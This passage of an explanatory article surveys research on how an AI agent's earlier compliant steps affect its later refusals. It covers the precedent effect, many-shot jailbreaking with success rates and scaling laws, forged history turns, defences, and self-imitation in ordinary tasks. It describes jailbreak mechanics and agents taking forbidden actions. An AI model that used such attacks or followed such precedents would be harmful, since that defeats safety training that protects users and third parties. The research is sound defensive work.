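# How an AI Agent's Earlier Compliance Affects Its Later Refusals

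## How an agent's past actions become part of its input

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task. It can run commands, read files, send messages or move money, and after each step it chooses the next one. Developers train the underlying models to refuse harmful requests. An agent refuses when it declines in words or withholds an action because the action is harmful or forbidden.

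Most tests of refusal give a model a single request and record its answer, but an agent seldom receives a request in isolation. If a harmful request arrives at step forty, the model reads it together with a record of the previous thirty-nine steps. Sometimes that record shows the agent carrying out a request it should have refused, or a similar one. The question is whether such compliance makes a later refusal less likely, by how much, and why.

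### From language model to agent

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more tokens. To build an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program, called the harness, that carries out the actions the model writes down. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, the coding agent made by OpenAI, where he works. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model answers with a message for the user, the process ends. Otherwise, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt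 to the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the loop as one line:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the context at step $t$, all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. The model writes the action $a_t$, the tool returns the observation $o_t$, and $\oplus$ means appending the pair to the end of the context. According to Gumaan, almost every agent framework implements this literally, adding the action word for word. The full record, from the first instruction to the last result, is called the agent's trajectory.

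Within a run, only the context connects one step to the next. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loop as updating the context but not the model. Codex resends the entire history with every call instead of relying on OpenAI's server to store it. An agent can write notes to a file, but they affect a later step only when a tool call reads them back into the context. So an agent "remembers" complying ten steps ago only by reading about it in its context.

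Codex avoids editing earlier text in the prompt because the server can reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the old one. When a user changes the agent's permissions partway through a run, Codex adds a message with the new permissions and leaves the earlier messages unchanged. An action that the old permissions allowed therefore stays in the prompt even if the new permissions forbid it. Models also have a maximum context length, so once a run passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. An early compliant step may then remain only in condensed form, or not at all.

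### What a model picks up from its context

A model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour through in-context learning, in which it picks up a pattern from examples in its input and applies it to the next case. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with translation. A zero-shot prompt only states the task, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Each example pairs a request with a response, and researchers call it a demonstration or a shot.

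The demonstrations need not be correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the right answers in the examples with random ones, and performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell across 12 models. Performance depended more on whether the examples showed the set of possible answers, the kind of input to expect and the overall layout of the sequence.

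Those are older models and harmless tasks, so the finding does not carry over directly to refusals. But it makes one worry about agents more concrete, because a trajectory alternates requests and actions in roughly the layout of a few-shot prompt. The earlier steps were not put there as examples, but little in the format distinguishes them from examples. If the agent complied with three earlier requests, complying with a fourth continues the pattern. Attackers exploit this tendency in many-shot jailbreaking by filling the context with invented examples of compliance.

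### How developers train refusals

After a model learns to predict text from a large corpus, developers train it further on conversations. Human raters or another model score its responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Refusal training has mostly used single harmful requests and the responses to them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that when the AI company Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training environments for harmlessness were chats without tool calls. Most had a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt in the user's message and few or no standing instructions.

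Kutasov and colleagues then added tool definitions and more varied instructions to the same requests, and the models improved faster on tests that give an agent an opportunity for blackmail or sabotage. The researchers call this gain small but significant. The tools weren't needed for the task, though, and a human user was always in the conversation, so the model got no practice in these environments at refusing partway through a long series of its own actions.

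A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in chat does not always refuse them when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave each harmful request to five open models, both as plain chat and with tools available, and used fixed rules to detect 20 kinds of forbidden tool call. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to a forbidden call when it had tools. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding a safety reminder to the instructions narrowed the gap between chat and tool use in all five models but did not eliminate it in any of them.

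The tool versions of the prompts also named specific tools, unlike the chat versions, so some of the gap may come from wording. The gap is not an effect of history, because each test was a single request with no earlier steps. An agent can therefore be this unreliable at its first step.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, argue more generally that alignment methods built for static text generation break down when a model must make a sequence of decisions with tools. Most refusal training began with single requests, but newer methods train on complete trajectories. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) lists several of these methods.

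### The precedent effect

The precedent effect is the change in the rate of harmful or forbidden actions that an earlier compliant step causes. To measure it, take two histories that match up to step $t$ except that one, $h^{+}$, contains a compliant step somewhere earlier and the other, $h^{-}$, does not. Write $F_t$ for the event that the agent takes a forbidden action at step $t$. Then

$$\Delta = \Pr(F_t \mid h^{+}) - \Pr(F_t \mid h^{-})$$

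*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this name and form for the special case in which the earlier step was itself correct. A model that judged every request on its own merits would have $\Delta = 0$. A positive value means that earlier compliance made the forbidden action more likely. The value could also be negative, if earlier compliance made the agent more careful.

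Here is an example with invented numbers. An office agent sends documents on request, and company rules forbid sending anything confidential outside the firm. At step 9 a user asks it to email the customer list to an outside address. In 1,000 runs, the history shows that at step 3 the agent emailed a confidential salary table to an outsider. In another 1,000 runs, step 3 shows it emailing a public brochure, and the rest of the context is the same. The agent sends the customer list in 180 runs of the first group and 60 of the second. The estimate is

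$$\Delta = 0.18 - 0.06 = 0.12$$

or 12 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the standard error is about 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 15. Runs that reuse the same few scenarios are not independent, which is why Tian and colleagues group related runs together when they compute their intervals.

The rate tripled, but a ratio can make a small change look dramatic when the baseline is close to zero. An increase from 1 run in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 is also a tripling, but a much smaller problem.

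The measured effect depends on what the matched history contains. Suppose that in a third invented group the agent refused at step 3 and then sent the customer list in only 20 of 1,000 runs. Compared with that group, the effect would be 16 points instead of 12, but the extra 4 points would come from the refusal lowering the rate, not from the compliance. Deleting step 3 would also change more than the compliance, because it would shorten the context and leave the agent with one fewer past action. A neutral step of similar length, like the brochure, is usually a better control.

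Researchers who can read a model's output probabilities don't need to estimate them by sampling. Gumaan, who studies failed tool calls rather than refusals, computes the probability that the model assigns to a particular action before and after a step enters the context. This detects shifts too small to change what the agent does in a given run.

### Where the earlier step comes from

The formula does not specify how the compliant step got into the history. In the simplest case, the model freely complied with a request earlier in the same run. Deployed agents build up much of their record this way. This case is the hardest to study, because the experimenter does not control which runs contain the step.

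Experimenters can instead write the past actions themselves. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gives a model a short scenario in which three harmful actions have already happened. In one scenario, the model has joined a chat that trades leaked exam material, paid for an exam packet and planned its revision around it. The model then picks one of four next actions, two safe and two unsafe. Every model gets the same past actions, so differences in the past cannot explain why models choose differently.

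This makes the test less realistic, because the model never took those actions. The benchmark describes them in the user's message instead of presenting them as the model's own earlier turns. Other experiments use a prefill, which is text or actions placed in the context as if the model had produced them, but a model may be able to detect that someone inserted them.

Attackers can also insert false steps into an agent's history. Rodríguez Salgado points to forged conversation turns that enter through material the agent reads, such as a web page. If a harness resends the whole history with each call, anyone who can tamper with that history before it is sent could also insert a step.

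Another model may also have taken the earlier step. A planner, a tool-using model and a verifier can share one growing log, so an unsafe action in the current model's input may come from a faulty planner or a model with weaker safety training.

All of these can look the same to the model that acts next, since it receives only text, but they differ in how much an experiment on each can establish. If a scripted history changes a model's behaviour, that shows that the record can affect its behaviour, but not how often agents would produce such a record on their own.

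### Why willing agents mislead

Agents that comply with a doubtful request early on may also tend to comply later, even if the early compliance has no effect on the later decisions. Finding this pattern in thousands of logs from deployed agents therefore doesn't show that early compliance causes later compliance.

In another invented population, half of the runs have lenient conditions, and the agent complies with any doubtful request with probability 0.6. The other half have strict conditions, and the probability is 0.05. By construction, the agent's early actions have no effect on its later ones. Among the runs that complied early, 92% are lenient, so 56% comply again later. Among the runs that refused early, only 30% are lenient, and 21% comply later. The 34-point gap arises entirely because lenient runs are more common among those that complied early.

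In real logs, the lenient conditions could be a persuasive cover story, loose standing instructions or a weaker model. Runs that start from identical prompts can also diverge. A model that reasons before acting may write at step 2 that the user seems to have authority, and Codex feeds that reasoning back into the context along with the tool calls. That sentence then makes compliance more likely at both step 3 and step 9, whether or not the action at step 3 influenced step 9.

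The simplest remedy is for the experimenter to hold the earlier step constant. Gumaan generates the failed action by a set rule, so every model gets byte-identical items. He decided against collecting each model's own mistakes because larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so each model would have faced a different test.

Tian and colleagues let the agent choose whether to act but control whether it gets the opportunity. Their agent works through a queue of ten items, with a forbidden item at position 7. Two versions of the queue differ only at position 3, where one has an item that resembles the forbidden one but that the agent is allowed to act on, and the other has an ordinary item. In the first version, agents acted on the lookalike in 59% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Dropping the runs in which the agent didn't act on it would reintroduce the selection problem, so they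 count every run in the version it started in, a practice called intention to treat in medical trials.

That keeps the comparison fair but understates the effect of acting on the lookalike. If an agent acts on it in 60% of runs, and doing so raises later violations by 20 points only in those runs, the measured difference is 12 points. That difference also combines the effect of acting on the item with the effect of reading it. To separate the two, Tian and colleagues take runs in which the agent acted on the lookalike, rewrite that one action as a skip, leave everything else in place and let the model decide again at the forbidden item. This isolates the effect of the action, but only for runs in which the agent originally acted on the lookalike.

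## Many-shot jailbreaking and the number of compliant examples

An experimenter who writes the whole history can choose how many compliant steps it contains. The best-studied experiments of this kind used chat models instead of agents and grew out of research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training. Anil, Durmus and colleagues reported in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that a model that refuses a harmful question asked alone often answers it after a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers other harmful questions.

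Anil and colleagues used a model without harmlessness training to write harmful questions and compliant answers. They shuffled hundreds of these pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added a new harmful question at the end and gave the whole text to the model under test as one input. The tested model had written none of the answers. Earlier work had shown that a handful of such examples could sometimes get a model to comply, but using hundreds became possible only when developers enlarged context windows. Anthropic's summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and a million or more for some models by April 2024.

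### How compliance rises with the number of examples

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The table gives the share of its replies that a classifier judged harmful, for four kinds of harmful question.

| Examples | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
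| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The attack barely worked with eight or fewer examples. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau even in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, although the rate for discrimination rose only three points over the last step. The rates are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 replies per cell. If so, a zero in the table is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, and the first rows do not rule out an effect from one or two examples.

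Milder misbehaviour took fewer examples. After about eight examples of an assistant insulting users who had asked harmless questions, Claude 2.0 gave insulting replies more than half the time. With more than about 128 examples in the prompt, all five models compared (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) almost always gave the malign answer to yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits.

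A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best of the attacks that HarmBench's developers had tried on that model. These are all models from 2023, and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had put some protections in place. Current models may behave quite differently, so the figures are best read as a measurement of the mechanism.

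### The power law

Counting harmful replies gives little information when almost every count is zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful reply, whether or not the model would have produced it. They found that this formula fitted the results:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

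The left side is the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the harmful reply's probability after $n$ examples, averaged over many questions. It is 0 when the reply is certain and higher when the reply is less likely, so a falling value means the attack is working better. On the right, $C$ sets the starting level, which is $C + K$ with one example. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the value falls as examples are added. The value never falls below $K$, however many examples the prompt contains.

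If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

$$\log(\text{NLL}) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

This is why the researchers refer to an intercept ($\log C$) and a slope (set by $\alpha$). They sometimes call the intercept the zero-shot level, but this is imprecise because the formula has no finite value at $n = 0$. An appendix gives a variant that is finite there.

Suppose the law holds with the illustrative values $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, using natural logarithms, and the harmful reply is one word long. With one example, the negative log-likelihood is 8, which corresponds to a probability of $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the negative log-likelihood, so the probability rises to 1.8% with 4 examples, 14% with 16, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256. Going from one example to four multiplies the probability by more than fifty,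 but a test with a few dozen questions could easily miss the change because the probability is still under 2%.

Converting the measure to a percentage works only for short replies. For a long reply, it scores one exact text out of countless possible harmful answers. On the malicious questions, the values ran into the hundreds even though the model often gave some harmful answer. For long replies, the law describes how the model's tendency shifts but doesn't give a success rate. Agarwal (2024) likewise found in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that this kind of prediction loss is a limited guide to how well a model performs after many examples.

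The same curve appeared on six tasks unrelated to safety, including trivia and common-sense reasoning. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning, which would make the attack hard to prevent without damaging that useful ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same level.

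### Whether safety training changes the level or the slope

With $K = 0$, the number of examples needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to some target $L$ is

$$n^{*} = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In the illustration above, reaching $L = 1$ takes 64 examples. If safety training doubles $C$ to 16, the attacker needs 256 examples, which won't fit in a context that holds 100 but will easily fit in one that holds 10,000. If training instead halves $\alpha$ to 0.25 and leaves $C$ at 8, the attacker needs 4,096. At $\alpha = 0$, extra examples have no effect.

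Anil and colleagues found that safety training mostly raised the intercept, making a harmful reply less likely at the start, but did not flatten the slope. They tracked both parameters during supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own responses). They then trained models directly against the attack, on prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless reply, and tested them with up to about 30. Again the intercept rose and the slope stayed about the same. Anthropic's summary describes the result as a delay, since harmful replies still appeared after enough examples. The researchers reported no error bars because they considered the trends more important than precise values, so the finding that the slope stayed about the same is based on the lines looking parallel.

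The difference between level and slope matters for an agent even when nobody is attacking it. A test with a single harmful request measures only the level, so two models could pass it equally well even if one model's refusals weaken much faster as compliant steps build up in the context.

### The replication and defence on Llama 3.1 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reached a more hopeful result. (Panickssery also worked on the 2024 paper.) They found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 conversations. Some had a series of harmful examples followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer. Others were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's general abilities.

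The next table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate. Each figure comes from 100 prompts. The longest attacks had 48 examples, except in the third set of harmful questions, where they had 28.

| Test set | Original, no examples | Original, 4 examples | Original, longest attack | Fine-tuned, longest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 5% | 4% | 44% | 2% |
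| Harmful questions, set 2 | 1% | 6% | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 1% | 3% | 21% | 4% |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96% | 0% |

The slope changed as well. For insults it went from −0.013 to 0.001, which is indistinguishable from flat. On sets 2 and 3 it was flat or slightly rising, so more examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely. On set 1 it was still negative, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would begin to appear at roughly 256 examples. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the 8,192-token limit in their tests but well within the roughly 128,000 that Llama 3.1 accepts.

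They also tested input sanitisation, a simpler defence in which the service that hosts the model removes any markers in the user's text that label parts of it as the assistant's. Attackers then have to invent their own labels. With the original model, this alone eliminated nearly all inappropriate replies on the three sets of harmful questions, but the model still produced insults in most cases. The researchers suspect that the small model could not parse the made-up labels, and that a larger one would.

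Ackerman and Panickssery think their fine-tuning changed the slope because half of their attack examples used such made-up labels, which forced the model to learn something more general. The number of examples used in training may matter as much. They trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful examples (65 for insults) and tested with at most 48, so every test fell within the training range. Anil and colleagues trained with up to ten and tested beyond that. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that a flat line up to 48 examples doesn't show what happens with several hundred.

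The side effects were mostly small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests, could still learn in context on a test task, and scored about the same on a standard conversation benchmark. In long ordinary conversations, though, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one.

### Whether harmless compliance counts too

In the attacks, nearly every example showed an assistant misbehaving, whereas most steps in an agent's record are usually harmless requests that it was right to carry out. If any kind of compliance made further compliance more likely, a long record of harmless steps would also make refusals less likely. Dai and Patel (2026) tested whether this happens in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*

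The prompts combined two kinds of example, written as earlier turns of a conversation. Benign examples paired a harmless request with a helpful answer, and harmful examples paired a harmful request with a compliant answer. Each conversation ended with one of 1,404 new harmful questions. Each question was run twice with different examples, and a classifier decided whether the model refused. Any response other than a refusal counted as compliance, even if it gave no usable harmful answer. Without any examples, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of the questions, OLMo 3.1 32B with 15.7%, Gemma 4 31B with 22.4% and Llama 3.1 8B with 33.8%.

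Dai and Patel first held the total number of examples constant, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the share that were harmful from none to all. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the share made a significant difference at every total, which should not happen if models learned only that "the assistant complies". GPT-OSS's compliance stayed low throughout, and its small differences vanished when the benign examples were harmless rewrites of the harmful ones.

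They then fixed the number of harmful examples, $N_h$, at 8, 16 or 32, and added increasing numbers of benign ones, $N_b$. To summarise the results they fitted a logistic regression for the probability $P$ of complying:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the additional effect of benign compliance, and it is zero if only harmful examples matter. It was −0.20 for Gemma, −0.18 for Llama, −0.01 for OLMo (not distinguishable from zero) and +0.03 for GPT-OSS. With natural logarithms, adding 31 benign examples multiplies the odds of complying by $32^{\beta_2}$. For Gemma, this halves the odds, lowering a 50% chance of complying to about 33%. For GPT-OSS, it would raise a 50% chance to about 53%.

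So in these four models, examples of compliance with harmless requests did not have the same effect as examples of compliance with harmful ones, and in two of the models they had the opposite effect. Llama is the clearest case. With 64 examples, a quarter of them harmful, its compliance rate was 10.5 points below its rate with no examples. The rate was 7 points above that baseline when half the examples were harmful, and 17 points above when three quarters were. Gemma was much more susceptible, and its rate rose by 34 to 42 points across the same three mixtures.

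The finding depends on the model's training. OLMo's developers publish versions from intermediate stages of training, and the version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning alone had a $\beta_2$ of +0.09, meaning that benign examples did make it more willing to answer harmful questions. The effect disappeared after the next stage, preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, and it did not return after a final round of reinforcement learning. This evidence comes from a single model family, and Dai and Patel leave open what changed inside the model.

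The position of the harmful examples also mattered. With 32 harmful and 32 benign examples, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, just before the question, and lowest when they came first or between two blocks of benign ones. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo.

In another experiment, Dai and Patel separated copying compliance from copying style by beginning every example answer with the same neutral label and checking whether the model adopted it. Llama used the label in 87% of its refusals, so it copied the form of the earlier answers but not their compliance. Gemma almost never used the label when it refused.

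### How far the analogy with agents goes

Dai and Patel's first comparison comes close to the precedent effect as defined earlier, because the number of examples stays the same and only the kind of compliance changes. The rising rates in the 2024 table are a weaker match, since going from 1 example to 205 also makes the context much longer. But length alone cannot explain the increase, because Anil and colleagues found that examples about discrimination failed to produce compliance on questions about deception, even in long prompts.

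An agent's record also differs from these prompts because the agent usually wrote it itself, whereas other models wrote the example answers in all three studies. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that training teaches a model to treat text in the assistant's role as its own kind of output and text in the user's role as coming from outside. In a trajectory the harness legitimately puts the agent's actions in the assistant's role, so input sanitisation has nothing to remove. This could make a real precedent stronger than an invented one. But a real precedent also gives the model less new information, because a model that complied freely at step 3 was already inclined to comply. One small hint comes from Dai and Patel, who generated their example answers with a version of GPT-OSS-20B whose refusals had been removed. The ordinary GPT-OSS-20B resisted these answers best, although they were presumably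 closer to its style than to that of the other models tested. Its safety training could easily account for that.

The number of compliant steps is the more obvious mismatch. An agent may take hundreds of steps, but few agents will have complied with a hundred harmful requests. On serious harms, the early rows of both tables suggest that a handful of examples does little. On insults, four examples took Llama from 2% to 42%. An agent's forbidden action is often an everyday act that some rule prohibits, like emailing a file to an outsider, so the insult results may be the better guide. The results on position also suggest that a single compliant step matters more immediately before the request than when thirty harmless steps separate the two.

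Finally, the examples in these prompts are unrelated questions in random order, while an agent's steps usually serve one task. Examples from every category except deception did produce compliance on deception questions, so Anil and colleagues concluded that variety matters more than a matching topic. An agent that has repeatedly bent one rule lacks that variety, so by this evidence its refusals should weaken more for similar requests than for different ones. But the steps of a task also depend on one another. A file that the agent should not have opened at step 3 may contain the address it needs at step 9, and stopping there would leave the job half done. These experiments cannot measure that pressure to continue, because their questions are independent.

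In an appendix, Anil and colleagues speculated that an agent pursuing a goal might drift away from its safety training during a long run even without an attacker, for instance by discovering from its context that a forbidden shortcut earns rewards. They ran no experiment on this.

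## How agents repeat their own earlier turns in ordinary tasks

An agent can repeat itself even when its history contains no harmful request. When it looks for the exit of a maze or shops on a simulated website, it often repeats its earlier steps even when they haven't worked. This tendency is called self-imitation. Experiments on ordinary tasks measure it without interference from safety training, and in several of them researchers delete or replace the model's own turns to see how those turns affected its behavior.

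### Diagonal attention

When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token in its context a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token contributes to the result. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined attention in agents partway through long tasks. They found that as an agent produced each token of a new reply, it gave unusually high weight to tokens at about the same position in its earlier replies. They call this pattern diagonal attention because the high weights form a diagonal line on a grid with the new reply along one side and an earlier reply along the other. They interpret it as a sign of conversational inertia, in which a model treats its own past replies as examples to imitate.

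To measure it, they ran the model once over a context, took the weights from its final layer and averaged them across attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own set of weights. For a new reply of $N$ tokens, the measure is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k}\;\sum_{|j-i|\le 5} w_{i,k,j}$$

where $w_{i,k,j}$ is the weight that token $i$ of the new reply puts on token $j$ of earlier reply $k$. The band of five tokens on either side allows for replies that don't line up exactly. As rounds accumulated, the share of attention going to the model's earlier replies rose steadily. The share going to the user's messages, which in these tasks carry the environment's feedback, stayed about the same even though those messages were accumulating too.

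### What a long history did to performance

Wan and colleagues then tested agents in eight text environments: a maze, household chores, online shopping, Minecraft-style crafting, a frozen lake with holes to avoid, Hangman, 2048 and the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour. They compared four ways of handling the agent's history. The first kept the whole history, up to a cap in some environments. The second kept only the last six rounds. The third cut the history back to the latest round each time it reached twelve rounds, and the fourth made the same cuts but added a summary of the removed rounds. The table gives average scores out of 100 across the eight environments.

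| Model | Whole history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing | Clearing with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

The two small open models scored about ten points lower with the whole history than with only the last six rounds. Self-imitation is only one possible reason, since every method that shortens the record also removes the environment's feedback, and models may handle long inputs badly. Comparing the last six rounds with periodic clearing controls better for length, because both give the model about the same amount of text on average. Clearing was still ahead by 4 points for Qwen and 5 for GPT-4o mini, though by less than 1 for Llama. A long record can also help, as it did for GPT-4o mini on household chores, where the model scored 62.0 with the whole history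 and 52.5 with the last six rounds.

A smaller maze experiment addresses the question of precedent more directly. Wan and colleagues started the agent from one fixed position but gave it a history containing one of two sets of four opening moves. One set headed efficiently towards that position (left, left, up, up), and the other went back and forth (right, left, right, left). They ran 64 episodes of up to 60 steps. After the back-and-forth opening, agents that saw only the last six rounds scored 3.1, equivalent to two successes, while agents with periodic clearing scored 32.8, equivalent to 21.

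The planted moves fall out of a six-round window within the first few steps, so they can't have influenced the later steps directly. Wan and colleagues conclude that the agent kept the bad pattern going by itself, because by then the window contained moves it had made under the influence of the planted ones. When the record was cut to a single round, the agent had no loop to copy.

### Training pairs from long and short histories

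If a longer history makes a model copy itself more, the same model with a shorter history should choose better actions. Wan and colleagues used this idea to build training data without anyone judging which action was better. At a given point in a task, they had the model choose one action given a long history and another given only the recent part of it. They discarded cases where the two actions matched, carried out the long-history action in the environment and added the result to both histories. This kept the agent on the poorer path, so the training data contained many examples of it repeating its earlier behavior.

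They collected 1,000 pairs per environment and fine-tuned 0.4% of the model's parameters with preference optimisation, marking the short-history action as the better one. Diagonal attention in Qwen3-8B fell by 11%, a larger drop than in its attention to earlier replies overall. Its average score with periodic clearing rose from 68.9 to 72.5. Llama's gain, from 59.2 to 59.8, was about as large as the standard error reported for Qwen, so it may be noise.

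The same training reduced diagonal attention and raised Qwen's score, and it could have changed other things too. Wan and colleagues say they don't claim to have shown that diagonal attention causes the poor performance. They call it a plausible mechanism, partly because earlier research had identified attention heads that copy patterns from the context.

### Sticking to earlier reasoning, good or bad

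In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same habit in conversations where the user keeps supplying information. They split a maths problem into pieces and revealed one per turn, or gave the whole problem with wrong numbers and corrected them one at a time. The model replied at every turn. GPT-4o then rated how closely the reasoning in the final answer followed the previous reply, on a scale from 1 (a fresh approach) to 5 (nearly identical).

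Most final answers followed the previous reply closely. The ratings had almost the same distribution whether the conversation ended with a right or a wrong answer, and the results were similar when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the rater. Chen and colleagues conclude that models stick to their earlier reasoning indiscriminately, a tendency they call contextual inertia.

In one of their examples, a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy, then says he went twice a week for six weeks, two hours each time. The model makes up a claim that insurance covers 80% of the cost. When the user says that an hour costs $125, the model calculates the correct total of $3,000, but then deducts the invented coverage and answers $600.

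To see how often this happens, Chen and colleagues examined wrong final answers to problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it received all the information at once. GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of these errors to wrong or misleading earlier replies, and the rest to a new mistake in the last turn. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and for GPT-5-mini, the share traced to earlier replies was also above 70%.

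The similarity ratings are weaker evidence of copying than they appear. Two answers to the same maths problem will resemble each other even if the model never sees the first, and following earlier reasoning is sensible when that reasoning is right. The researchers also sorted conversations by whether the final answer was correct, not by whether the previous reply was sound. A training experiment gives better evidence that the copying is a habit. After Chen and colleagues rewarded models for matching the answers they gave when shown all the information at once, similarity fell in conversations that had previously gone wrong and stayed high in those that had gone right.

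The history also seems to affect how often a model answers correctly more than whether it can. When a task was revealed one piece per turn, the chance that a single attempt was right fell by more than 20% on average, but the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right fell by less than 7%.

### Conversations without the model's replies

A more direct test is to remove the model's earlier replies from the conversation. For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) drew 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from public chat logs. They had four models (Qwen3-4B, a distilled 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2) answer each user message with different amounts of the history. GPT-5 compared each answer with the one the same model gave when given the full history.

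The table shows how many of the four models gave answers that held up. Huang and colleagues used a lenient standard, under which a set of answers held up if it won significantly more often, if the difference was not significant, or if the two confidence intervals lay no more than ten percentage points apart.

| What the model saw besides the new message | Quality held up | Stayed on topic |
|---|---|---|
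| User messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 | 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 | 4 |
| User messages, with replies blanked out | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Models could usually do without the full text of their old replies, but most did worse when those replies were removed entirely. The loss was small partly because 36.4% of the later messages were new requests that didn't depend on anything earlier.

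The replies in this test came from the logs, and other models had written most of them. When Huang and colleagues fed each model its own replies instead, the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better with their replies blanked out, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them left in. In this version, though, the users had been responding to the original replies, so a model's own replies fit the conversation less well and should be less useful.

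Huang and colleagues also looked for cases where an earlier reply caused an error in a later one. In one case, a user asks for code using one plotting method and later asks for another, and the model carries over a setting that belongs only to the first. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged such carry-over in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies (14.3%). For the three most common kinds, the researchers replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge no longer flagged any of the 96 cases. This is partly expected, since a model can't carry over an error from replies that have been removed, but it does show that length alone did not cause the errors.

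In one of these reruns, GPT-5.2 noticed that the text was nonsense but still took it for its own, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

### Which turns had an effect

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as they were and had the model write its final answer again. As in the maths experiments, the user revealed each task piece by piece, but the conversations covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and choosing function calls. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

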